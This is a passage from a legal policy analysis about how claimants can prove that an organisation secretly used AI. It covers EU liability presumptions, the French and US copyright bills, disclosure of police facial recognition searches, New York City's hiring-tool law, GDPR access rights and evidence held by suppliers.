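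Deployers can also object that nobody should have to prove a negative. A party can often do so by proving what it did instead. Tai He could have shown its production records, and Danfoss could have explained its supplements. An employer can show who read an application and when, if somebody wrote it down. The objection is strongest for small organisations that make decisions informally and have never needed such records. A presumption that took effect without warning would penalise them for lacking records even if they had not used AI.

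A legislature could reduce that unfairness by applying the presumption only to decisions made after a fixed date, so that deployers would know what to record. It could also leave the burden of persuasion with the claimant but specify what evidence rebuts the presumption. A manager's general denial would not be enough, but a dated note from the decision-maker or the file's access history would be. The claimant would then at least have a record to test, and an honest deployer would not lose merely because the judge could not decide whom to believe.

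## What liability and copyright rules for AI presume

Lawmakers and scholars have drafted several presumptions for disputes about AI. Most presume something about a known AI system, such as a defect. Two copyright proposals do presume use, but it is a known AI developer's use of somebody's book or song.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, which the EU corrected in May). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The old directive still applies to earlier products.

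Suppose a clinic gives a patient ten times the right dose of a drug. She believes the clinic's AI dosing software set the dose, but the clinic says a nurse calculated it by hand. She sues the company that made the software.

Article 9 may help her most. If she presents facts and evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim", the court must order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence. She needs some reason to think the software was involved, such as proof that the clinic had installed it on her ward, but she does not have to prove its involvement first, which eases the Catch-22 over access. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, the European Union also expects defendants to create new documents by compiling the evidence they hold,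 so a manufacturer might have to list every dose its software recommended that day.

But Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the software runs on the clinic's own servers, the manufacturer may have no log to disclose, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

Article 10 leaves the patient to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then has the court presume a defect in any of these situations:

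- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

The recitals apply the second presumption to products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. Once the AI Act's logging rules take effect, a court could presume that dosing software without the required logging was defective.

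None of this would show that the software chose her dose. If the manufacturer withheld a log of whether the software had run, the court would presume that the software was defective, but not that it had run. If a nurse worked out the dose by hand, a defect in the software could not have affected it.

The presumptions about causation come closer to presuming use. Under Article 10(3), if the patient establishes a defect and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. Suppose an inspection found that the software sometimes misplaces a decimal point. A tenfold overdose fits that defect, and software cannot cause an overdose unless somebody uses it, so a court that read the article literally would in effect presume use. The manufacturer would answer that nurses misplace decimal points too, and that the article applies only if the product was involved.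 The patient's argument would be weaker if the court had merely presumed the defect because of withheld evidence, since there would be no particular flaw to match to her injury.

Under Article 10(4), a claimant who has received disclosure but still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link need only show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. This matters in countries where the ordinary civil standard of proof is close to certainty. The recitals give machine learning as an example of technology complex enough to cause such difficulties, and say that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

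Whether a nurse opened a program is a simple question, but the record that would answer it is missing. Under Article 10(4), the difficulties may arise "in particular" from technical or scientific complexity, so the patient could argue that a missing record also counts. She would still need evidence that the software probably chose the dose. The recitals reject a full reversal of the burden of proof, which makes a generous reading of the article harder to defend.

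### Which deployers and which harms

The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, and normally doesn't cover a clinic that only uses someone else's software. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, and it can also become liable if it substantially modifies a product and puts it into service. The directive could apply to a European insurer that built its own forecasting tool, as UnitedHealth's subsidiary did.

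Even then, the directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used solely for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves. A patient whose health worsened after an insurer stopped her rehabilitation might have a claim, but a family that only had to pay the bills would not, and neither would a job applicant whom an algorithm rejected.

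### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a companion law on 28 September 2022 that would have covered more of these people. *AI Liability* (2024), a policy brief from the German think tank cep, describes the proposal's two main tools, disclosure of evidence and a presumption of causality. The proposal applied to fault-based claims, which could include discrimination claims against a deployer where national law allowed them.

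A court could have ordered a developer or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. The claimant would have had to show that her claim was plausible and, if she had not yet sued, to ask the company for the evidence first. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care at issue.

The other presumption connected that fault to the system's output. Suppose an employer failed to monitor a recruitment tool as the law required, and the tool gave an applicant a low score. She would have had to show:

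1. that the employer was at fault, unless the court presumed it;
2. that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the score; and
3. that the score caused her loss.

The court would then have presumed that the employer's fault led to the score. The third condition requires the applicant to prove that the tool produced a score and that the score mattered, so if the employer denied using the tool, she would still have had to prove that it did. As in the Product Liability Directive, the disclosure rule would have helped her more than the presumption, because a court could have ordered the release of a system's records on mere suspicion.

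The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back. A revived directive with the same three conditions would again require the claimant to prove that AI was used.

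### A presumption of malfunction

In *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, Hiller and Sewell propose that American judges create a presumption without waiting for legislation. When somebody uses an opaque, advanced AI system to make consequential decisions about individuals, the court would presume that the system malfunctioned, for instance through bias, unless the developer or vendor rebutted this. They want the duty to explain a decision to fall on those best able to explain it. They extend the idea to disparate impact claims, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another, and apply it to a current employment case.

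Their proposal works well when a deployer admits using an AI system but says nobody can explain its results. It helps much less when the deployer denies using one, because the presumption arises only after the claimant establishes that an advanced system was used in the decision. Cigna describes PxDx as simple software that matches codes, so a patient would first have to prove that description wrong. She would also struggle to show that the system was opaque without being able to identify it.

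A presumption that applies only to known AI use also gives deployers a reason to hide that use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deployer faces a $100,000 claim. If it admits using AI, it has a 20% chance of losing without the presumption and a 60% chance with it, for an average loss of $20,000 or $60,000. If it denies using AI, the claimant has a 10% chance of proving use anyway, and the deployer then faces the same odds as if it had admitted it. Otherwise the claim fails. Courts can punish a false denial only if someone proves it was false, so the penalty would have to be at least $180,000 without the presumption and $540,000 with it to make denial unprofitable.

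### The French bill on cultural works

A French bill named after Senator Laure Darcos does presume use, in this case the use of copyrighted works to train AI. A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her books has much the same problem as a claimant in an undisclosed-use case, because the developer holds the training records. In her case, though, the developer is already known to have an AI model.

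The French Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would require civil courts to presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work once an *indice*, or clue, made this plausible. The clue could concern the system's development, deployment or output. The provider could rebut the presumption, which would also apply to lawsuits already under way. The Senate adopted the bill on 8 April 2026.

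The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government and parliament on draft laws, reviewed an earlier version of the bill in March. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) stressed that the bill presumes use, not infringement. A developer that failed to rebut the presumption could still win by showing that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining covered the use. The Conseil also recommended replacing the verb *exploité* (exploited) with *utilisé* (used), because *exploité* refers to a French exploitation right that includes the EU's reproduction right, which only EU lawmakers can define.

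A single clue is enough, and the Conseil d'Etat lists a broad range of possible clues: the system's answers, technical reports, scientific articles, a developer's public statements, or facts revealed by discovery in a foreign court. This test is easier to meet than the one for secret manufacturing processes in § 295, which also requires a reasonable effort to find out what happened.

It is less clear who loses if the judge remains undecided. The words "sauf preuve contraire" (unless proved otherwise) suggest that the developer would. But the Conseil describes the usual process, in which a judge weighs everything both sides produce without placing the burden entirely on either. The bill may therefore shift less of the burden to the developer than its wording implies.

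Several deputies have criticized the trigger. Latombe fears lawsuits based on similar style alone and would require the clues to be unequivocal and consistent with one another. His concern is reasonable, since a model could learn to imitate a novelist from reviews and fan sites without processing any of her books. Midy wants to remove clues about deployment because the company that runs a system is usually not the one that built it. For example, if a bookshop uploads a novel to its own chatbot, the chatbot may quote the novel even though the developer never trained the model on it.

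Others object that developers cannot prove they did not use a work. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), a column in the French business news site Journal du Net, calls such negative proof impossible and argues that requiring it would multiply lawsuits and harm French AI. Maillard, in *Amendement N° 25*, points out that French law requires those who rely on the data mining exception to destroy the copies afterwards, and argues that this leaves them with no means of proof.

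A developer that destroys its copy of a work could still keep a list of the files it collected, with a digital fingerprint of each. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from. A list of files would settle a claim about a particular e-book file more easily than one about a poem that thousands of websites have copied. The Conseil expects developers to be able to ask for a court-appointed expert, who would work under rules protecting trade secrets.

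Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N°AC4*, proposed deleting the bill's only article, using arguments from France's national bar council, including that EU law already harmonises this field. The Conseil had concluded in March that the bill changes only how parties prove a violation, which EU law leaves largely to member states. Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reports that the trade association Afnum and the French developer Mistral also oppose the bill. Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that the companies warning that some models might leave France gave no examples.

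The Senate passed the bill unanimously, but it has stalled in the lower house, the Assemblée nationale. Burnod (2026) reports in *Assemblée nationale* that deputies failed to reach it in June. A committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November, but deputies ran out of time again the next day, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

### The TRAIN Act

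The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would penalise AI developers that do not disclose their training records when subpoenaed. According to the Office of Senator Welch's *TRAIN Act of 2025 Section by Section Summary* (2025), a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained a generative AI model on her work would swear a declaration to that effect. A federal district court would then issue a subpoena for training records "sufficient to identify with certainty" whether the developer used the work. If the developer did not comply, courts would presume that it copied the work, though it could rebut this presumption.

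Under the TRAIN Act, the owner needs only a sincere belief, which avoids the Catch-22 almost entirely. The presumption resembles the sanction federal judges can already impose for defying a disclosure order, but the owner would not have to persuade a judge that her request was justified. Like the French bill, the Act does not settle whether the copying was lawful.

A threshold this low could produce many requests. LexBlog expects critics to raise the administrative burden and confidentiality, and notes that courts could punish requests made in bad faith. A developer that falsely answers "we did not use your work" has still responded, so the owner would have to prove the answer false before arguing that the developer failed to comply. Courts might also have to decide whether a developer that never kept such records has failed to comply.

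The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists the Senate bill as introduced. The House has its own version.

| Rule | Trigger | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive, Art. 10(2) | Withheld evidence, breach of a safety rule or obvious malfunction | The product was defective |
| Same, Art. 10(3) | A defect, and harm typical of it | The defect caused the harm |
| Same, Art. 10(4) | Excessive difficulty, and a likely defect or causal link | The defect, the causal link or both |
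| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Disobeying a disclosure order | The company breached its duty of care |
| Same | Fault that probably influenced an output, and harm from that output | The fault led to the output |
| Hiller and Sewell's proposal | An opaque, advanced AI system used for consequential decisions | The system malfunctioned |
| French bill | A clue that makes use of a work plausible | The AI provider used the work |
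| TRAIN Act | Failure to comply with a subpoena | The developer copied the work |

### Could a copyright presumption work against deployers?

Either copyright proposal could be a model for a law on undisclosed AI use. Under a version of the TRAIN Act, a rejected job applicant could demand the records of any software that scored her application, and a court would presume that AI had scored it if the employer ignored her. The presumption would not apply if the employer replied that it had not used AI. A version of the French bill would help her even then, provided that she had some indication that it had.

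The French trigger is easier to justify in copyright, though, because developers train models on very large collections of text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has used 80% of the published novels available online, while 20% of employers screen applications with AI. A weak clue with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the probability that the developer used a particular novel from 80% to 89%, but would raise the probability that an employer used AI screening from 20% to only 33%. If one such clue were enough to trigger the presumption against employers, the presumption would be wrong about two-thirds of the time before they had offered any evidence.

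## Duties to disclose AI use, and records held by suppliers

A legislature can require deployers to disclose their AI use instead of presuming it. An employer that used AI to score job applicants without telling them would then have broken the law, so a rejected applicant would have a complaint even if the score made no difference. But only an employer that used AI can break this duty, so someone still has to find out that it did. Police use of facial recognition is a good test of such duties, because American prosecutors already owe defendants more disclosure than most deployers owe anyone.

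### What defendants learn about facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photo of an unknown person, called the probe image, with a database of known faces and returns a ranked list of similar ones. Detectives usually pick a candidate from the list and show that person's photo to a witness. If the witness recognises the face, the police can report an eyewitness identification without mentioning the software.

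The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) shows how common it is for police not to disclose the technology's role in their cases. Reporters requested records from more than 100 police departments that had publicly acknowledged using facial recognition, and 30 supplied reports and warrants from more than 1,000 cases. Officers often wrote that they had identified someone "through investigative means" or credited a human source. A Louisiana detective swore that a "credible source" had pointed to Quran Reid, when the source was a facial recognition program. Reid spent six days in jail over purchases in a state he said he had never visited. The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, attached a message to each search result asking officers not to document the lead.

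Miami's police ran 2,500 searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests. Only 1 in 16 of those arrested learned that the police had used the software. The reporters worked this out by comparing the department's internal search logs with court files and interviewing some of those arrested. No single defendant could have done this. The county's chief prosecutor said that in the vast majority of cases the police had not told her office they had used the software.

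The Miami figure may be slightly too low, because the reporters could not reach everyone and the police said they had run some searches solely to find a suspect's social media. As an estimate for the whole country, it could be too high, because the departments that refused to supply arrest records are unlikely to be more open with defendants than those that agreed.

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, but American courts disagree about whether this covers facial recognition. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), the defence had not received the other possible matches, but a Florida court found no *Brady* violation because Willie Lynch had not shown a reasonable probability that they would have changed the verdict. Lesley's *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (2026) also cites a 2025 Michigan decision, *People v.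 Clark*, as an example of courts rejecting as "too speculative" requests to find out whether police used the technology at all. This is the same Catch-22 over access, because a defendant who does not know about a search cannot show why its results matter.

A few states have passed laws that require disclosure. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave the *Post* documents showing that they had disclosed every use since such a law took effect there in 2022. These documents are encouraging, but they cover only one department and would omit any search that an officer never recorded.

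### What New Jersey prosecutors must hand over

New Jersey's courts have gone further than most. In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950. A state intelligence centre searched for his face and found no match, so detectives sent the footage to the New York Police Department (NYPD). An analyst there offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match", and two shop employees then picked Arteaga's photo from a set.

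Arteaga's lawyer asked for 13 items, including the software's name and version, its source code and error rates, the edited probe images, the full list of candidates and the analyst's qualifications. The prosecution supplied two. The trial judge refused the rest because the New York Police Department (NYPD) held the information. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision. It treated the NYPD as part of the prosecution team because the department had run the search at New Jersey's request, and held that prosecutors had to get the records themselves.

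The prosecutors never obtained the records. The NYPD declined to provide the information, according to the *Post*, and prosecutors reduced the charges. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* recounts that Arteaga maintained his innocence but pleaded guilty after nearly four years in jail. A New Jersey court could order the state's prosecutors to obtain the records, but it had little power over a police force in another state.

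The New Jersey Supreme Court took up the issue in the case of Tybear Miles, whom a grand jury had charged with murdering Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City in June 2021. A confidential informant watched footage recorded about two blocks from the shooting, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy", and gave police the man's Instagram username. An officer ran the profile picture through a facial recognition system belonging to a joint New York and New Jersey programme against drug trafficking, and Miles was among the results. The informant then identified the man in Miles's police photo as Fat Daddy. Miles's sister and former girlfriend recognised him in images recorded about 90 minutes before the shooting, but no witness identified him as the gunman.

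Justice Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, wrote for a unanimous court on 24 June that judges should not apply *Arteaga*'s 13 items as a checklist. In this case, prosecutors must disclose two kinds of information:

- which tools the police used, including the software's name, maker and version, its known performance, the database and the operator; and
- how they used them, including the original probe image, any edited copies and the photos that the software returned.

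Fasciale expected this to be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. The results could matter to Miles's defence, because he ranked only eighth out of ten in one of two searches.

Prosecutors may withhold the source code and other proprietary information for now. They must first show good cause for secrecy, and Miles must then show a "particularized need". His lawyer had conceded that he didn't know whether the code would help. As in *Lokken*, someone trying to prove that AI was used would lose little by being denied the code.

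Lesley describes the ruling as requiring the state to disclose "any use" of facial recognition. That is a fair reading of the court's reasoning, but the court was not dealing with a hidden search. The State of New Jersey (2026) pointed out in its brief that it had given Miles the police report recording the officer's use of the technology. It was still unclear which system had produced the results. The New Jersey State Police found no record of a request, Miles's name or the case number, but this did not show that no search had happened, since the officer had used the joint programme's system. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top court orders disclosures in N.J. cops’ use of facial recognition technology* quotes a civil liberties lawyer who said that nobody outside knew which agency was ultimately responsible for it.

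Prosecutors cannot disclose a search they don't know about, but courts can at least make them ask the police. In July 2026, prosecutors in Washington, D.C., promised to get more details from the police about a facial recognition search that led to Marquis Foster's arrest for a shooting, and the judge ordered them to share the answers with the defence, according to Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest*.

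### The search that the fire department ran

Zuhdi Ahmed's lawyers found out that an agency outside the police had run the decisive search. Police suspected Ahmed, a student, of throwing a rock at a pro-Israeli protester near Columbia University in April 2024. The NYPD's own software could not identify the person in the footage, and its policy normally allowed officers to search only arrest and parole photos. The NYPD then published a wanted notice.

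On 3 June, a fire marshal emailed the detective on the case to say he had run the picture "through our facial" and it had matched someone who graduated from Ossining High School in 2022. The fire department used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos taken from the internet. About two hours later, the marshal sent links to the Clearview results and to photos of a school play and prom, and offered to get a driving licence photo if the detective could find a name. The detective replied within a minute with a name, date of birth and licence number. "Bingo", the marshal wrote back. Police showed an altered version of the licence photo to the complainant, who picked out Ahmed.

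These emails are direct evidence of use. They establish who ran the search, on which picture and with which product, and the detective's thanks show that the search influenced the investigation. But as Judge Valentina Morales explained in *The People of the State of New York v. Zuhdi A* (2025), prosecutors did not realise that the fire department held relevant records until Ahmed's lawyers pressed them to question the detective further. The prosecutors also gave conflicting accounts of how the marshal became involved.

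Morales held that the marshal had acted as a law enforcement officer, so the law treated his records as in the prosecutors' possession. New York prosecutors must certify that they have made diligent efforts to disclose what they owe before they can declare themselves ready for trial. Morales found the certificates in this case invalid, which meant the prosecutors had run out of time, and she dismissed the case under the speedy-trial rules. Ahmed did not have to prove that the match was wrong or that the missing records would have helped him. New York's rule is therefore much stronger than the one applied in *Lynch*, although it still depended on a defence lawyer asking the right question.

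The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) describes another misattributed search. In a public lewdness case, the NYPD's facial recognition section told a detective that it had found no match. A few hours later, she reported a possible match from the same section. The department's internal case records showed that the match came from a different unit, in the Intelligence Division. Police arrested Trevis Williams, who did not fit the description the victim gave, and the society calls the arrest wrongful. Someone who read only the detective's second report would have known that police used facial recognition but would have asked the wrong unit for its records.

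New York's POST Act also requires the NYPD to report publicly on its surveillance tools. City investigators have regularly found that the NYPD does not comply, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. Even a compliant report on the NYPD's own tools would not have alerted Ahmed to one that the fire department had bought.

### When employers decide whether the law applies

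Prosecutors have a judge and an opposing lawyer to check them, but New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, leaves much more to the deployer. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to assess candidates must have an independent auditor test it each year for race and sex bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

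The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it override other conclusions. An employer that ranks every applicant with AI can therefore post nothing if it decides that its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than work experience.

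In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires, searching as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. An employer without a notice might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. They call this condition "null compliance".

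A missing notice is therefore almost no evidence of whether an employer uses AI. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40% of employers use AI to rank applicants, that one in ten of those posts a notice, and that employers without AI never do. A missing notice then lowers the probability that an employer uses AI from 40% to 37.5%. A posted notice is practically an admission that the employer uses an AI tool, but it does not show that the tool scored a particular applicant.

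The published audits may also understate bias in these tools. Nearly all of them reported that the tool selected every group at a rate at least 80% of the most favoured group's, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. Employers with worse results could have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to them.

New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and three-quarters of those calls never reached the department.

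The auditors found 17 cases to the department's 1, which shows that the department could have found many more with the information already available. But the auditors' cases were only "potential" ones, because a company's website doesn't show how much weight its recruiters gave to a score. Relying on complaints was also unlikely to work, since candidates who haven't been told about a tool have little reason to complain about it.

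The fines give an employer little reason to disclose its AI use voluntarily. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counted separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could owe $374,000. If it puts its chance of being caught at 1%, its expected fine is $3,740. If compliance costs $20,000, hiding the tool is cheaper unless the chance of detection is above about 5%.

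As with decision files, the city could fix part of this by requiring every employer to state whether any software scored, ranked or filtered applicants, however much weight the employer gave the result. Anyone could then check online for missing statements. A false "no" would still be hard to expose, but it would be a specific claim that a supplier's invoice could contradict.

### The right to ask in Europe

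Under Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that holds someone's personal data must, if that person asks, disclose "the existence of automated decision-making" and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". It normally has a month to answer.

The EU's Court of Justice explained the second part of this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides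 how much she may see. This procedure is similar to confidential inspection by a neutral expert.

Nobody in that case disputed that there had been an automated credit check. A person who only suspects an automated decision can ask about it without first proving it, because the right covers the existence of such a decision as well as its logic. But the deployer answers the question, and the article refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. An employer whose recruiter clicked "reject" after reading an AI score may sincerely answer that it made no such decision.

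Courts have made it harder to avoid these duties by pointing to human involvement in a decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber, which claimed staff had reviewed its decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts, had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. A rule requiring Uber to explain its process helped the drivers, but they also knew that Uber's software had flagged them for fraud. An applicant who has received only a rejection would have less evidence that software was involved.

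She should therefore ask for more than Article 15(1)(h) offers. The rest of the article does not depend on whether a decision was automated:

- She can request a copy of her personal data, which would include any score attached to her name.
- She can ask who received the data. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), the Court of Justice held that an organisation must generally name the actual recipients if asked, so an employer that sent her CV to an AI supplier should identify it.
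- She can ask when and why somebody consulted her data. The court recognised this right in *Pankki S* (C-579/21), which concerned a bank's access logs, although she cannot usually learn which employees looked.

Each of these answers could reveal AI use even if people disagree about what "solely automated" means. If she doubts them, she can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the deployer's records and inspect its systems, though neither the answers nor a complaint would recover a score the deployer has already deleted.

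An explanation is also less useful than evidence. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms in 19 countries. Among the disputes that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least partial access to evidence, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases people bring. The coding also widens the gap, because claimants who could make a specific, testable claim about the system were counted as having partial access, and such cases tend to be strong anyway. More importantly, Stewart included a dispute only if an algorithm had played a material role, so the data would not include anyone who never managed to prove that there was an algorithm.

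### What suppliers know

If a deployer bought its AI from another company, that supplier also holds evidence, including the contract, invoices and perhaps the logs. The supplier may have no reason to support the deployer's denial. In American federal courts, a party can subpoena documents from a company outside the lawsuit. English courts can order a non-party to disclose documents, in some cases before anyone has sued. In *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1973), a patent owner knew that somebody was importing its chemical but did not know who. The House of Lords ordered the customs authorities to name the importers.

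The closest AI equivalent is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the hiring platform Workday and received rejections. One came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in federal court in California. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

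Workday argued that this group should not include people assessed by HiredScore, an AI product it bought after Mobley sued. Lin disagreed in July 2025 and ordered Workday to provide a list of the customers that had enabled HiredScore's AI features. The list was meant to help identify the group's members, and Lin had not decided whether anyone had suffered discrimination. But the list could also expose an employer that had told applicants it used no AI.

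Such a list is stronger evidence than a contract because it shows that the employer switched the features on. It would not show that the features scored a particular applicant. The employer might have enabled them for only some jobs, or hired people without opening the results. But because Workday runs the software for its customers, it may also hold the records for each application. An applicant who knows that the employer is on the list has good grounds for requesting hers.

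If a supplier charges by use, its invoices can help show whether AI was used on a particular claim. Suppose an insurer decided 4,000 claims in a month and paid for 3,900 AI forecasts. If each forecast covered a different claim, there is a 97.5% chance that any given claim had one. If staff ran every forecast twice, the forecasts covered only 1,950 claims, and the chance drops to about 49%. The claimant should therefore ask what the supplier was counting and, if possible, request the file numbers. A company that sells access to a language model keeps similar billing records, but they may show only the number of requests and not what they concerned.

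A supplier may withhold records to protect a customer, or because its contract requires it to keep the relationship secret. New Jersey Monitor reports that some facial recognition companies make police sign non-disclosure agreements. But a supplier facing a lawsuit may want to shift responsibility to its customers, as NSO did when WhatsApp sued it.

### Procurement records and insiders

Public bodies usually have to keep records of what they buy, and freedom of information laws often let outsiders see them. In 2022, a court ordered the NYPD to release documents about its facial recognition technology. New Jersey Monitor reports that the documents showed the police had used Clearview. After the Ahmed emails came to light, the Legal Aid Society (2025) sued New York's fire department for its records on facial recognition.

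Contracts can also help explain why a deployer does not disclose its use of AI. Clearview's agreements with several police departments stated that its results were not "permitted to be used as admissible evidence", according to the *Post*. An officer who takes that clause seriously has a reason to leave the search out of a report even if the match is correct.

The lack of a contract proves much less. Clearview gave police officers free trials, which leave no purchase order. BuzzFeed News reported in February 2020, from leaked company documents, that people at the NYPD had run more than 11,000 Clearview searches, although the department denied having a formal contract. Managers at other agencies told BuzzFeed that their agencies did not use the product, and only later learned that employees had used it.

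An insider who ran the tool, or watched a colleague run it, can give direct evidence of use even where no log survives. Insiders can also supply internal documents, like those behind ProPublica's report on Cigna. But an insider may know only that the company had a tool, or may repeat what others said. A dismissed employee may also have a grudge. A court will give the account more weight if it matches something the witness could not have invented, such as an invoice or the wording of an internal instruction.

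Insiders take risks by speaking, so the law sometimes protects or pays them. The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. In the United States, the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money. That person normally keeps between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. If a contractor billed a public agency for case reviews by nurses but had an AI system do them, a nurse who knew this could sue. A recruiter whose private employer secretly screens job applicants with AI would have no such reward for reporting it, because the employer makes no claim for public money.

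## How a party can prove it did not use AI

Shifting the burden of proof to deployers is fair only if those that did not use AI have a realistic way to show it.

How hard it is for a party to prove it did not use AI depends partly on what the court demands. A German university has to prove that a student cheated, but it can use *Anscheinsbeweis* (prima facie proof), which lets a court infer cheating from a typical pattern. DFN's *Täuschung durch KI-Einsatz bei universitären Prüfungen* (2024) explains that the student must then point to circumstances that make an atypical explanation possible in her case. That is easier than proving that she used no AI.

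### A denial

A sworn denial is the weakest evidence, because most people who hid their AI use would deny it too. It is stronger if it comes from the person who did the work and can describe how they did it. A manager who swears that "we don't use AI" may not know what the staff paste into a chatbot.

Sometimes a denial is enough. In a complaint to the OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, an MBA student said a detector had found that the feedback on a dissertation was partly AI-generated. The university denied this. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) reports that the adjudicator thought it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than the detector's result. A second marker had also assessed the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the marking. These checks show that people judged the work, but a marker could still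 have used a chatbot to word the comments.

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, was accused of using AI after the detector Turnitin scored his history essay as 100% AI-generated. He denied it and submitted results from two other detectors, both of which put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university still upheld the charge and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

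In January 2026, a New York judge annulled that finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). The judge ruled this way partly because Newby's professor had undermined the charge by emailing him after the decision to suggest that he contest it. The university had also ignored the other detectors' results, denied him an adviser, and had the same official decide the case and handle the appeal. The judge did not find that Newby had written the essay without AI. Newby's two detector results could not have proved that, although they did show that at least one of the three detectors was wrong.

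The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang from a doctoral programme over alleged AI use in an exam in 2024. At the hearing, his advocate began generating new ChatGPT answers to challenge the university's findings. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* reports that the chair stopped the demonstration because the panel "does not create new evidence". The panel relied on testimony from faculty and on Yang's inconsistent explanations. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that a state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026. The ChatGPT demonstration would probably have shown little, because ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time, so a new answer unlike Yang's would be unsurprising even if he had used it.

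### Drafts and working notes

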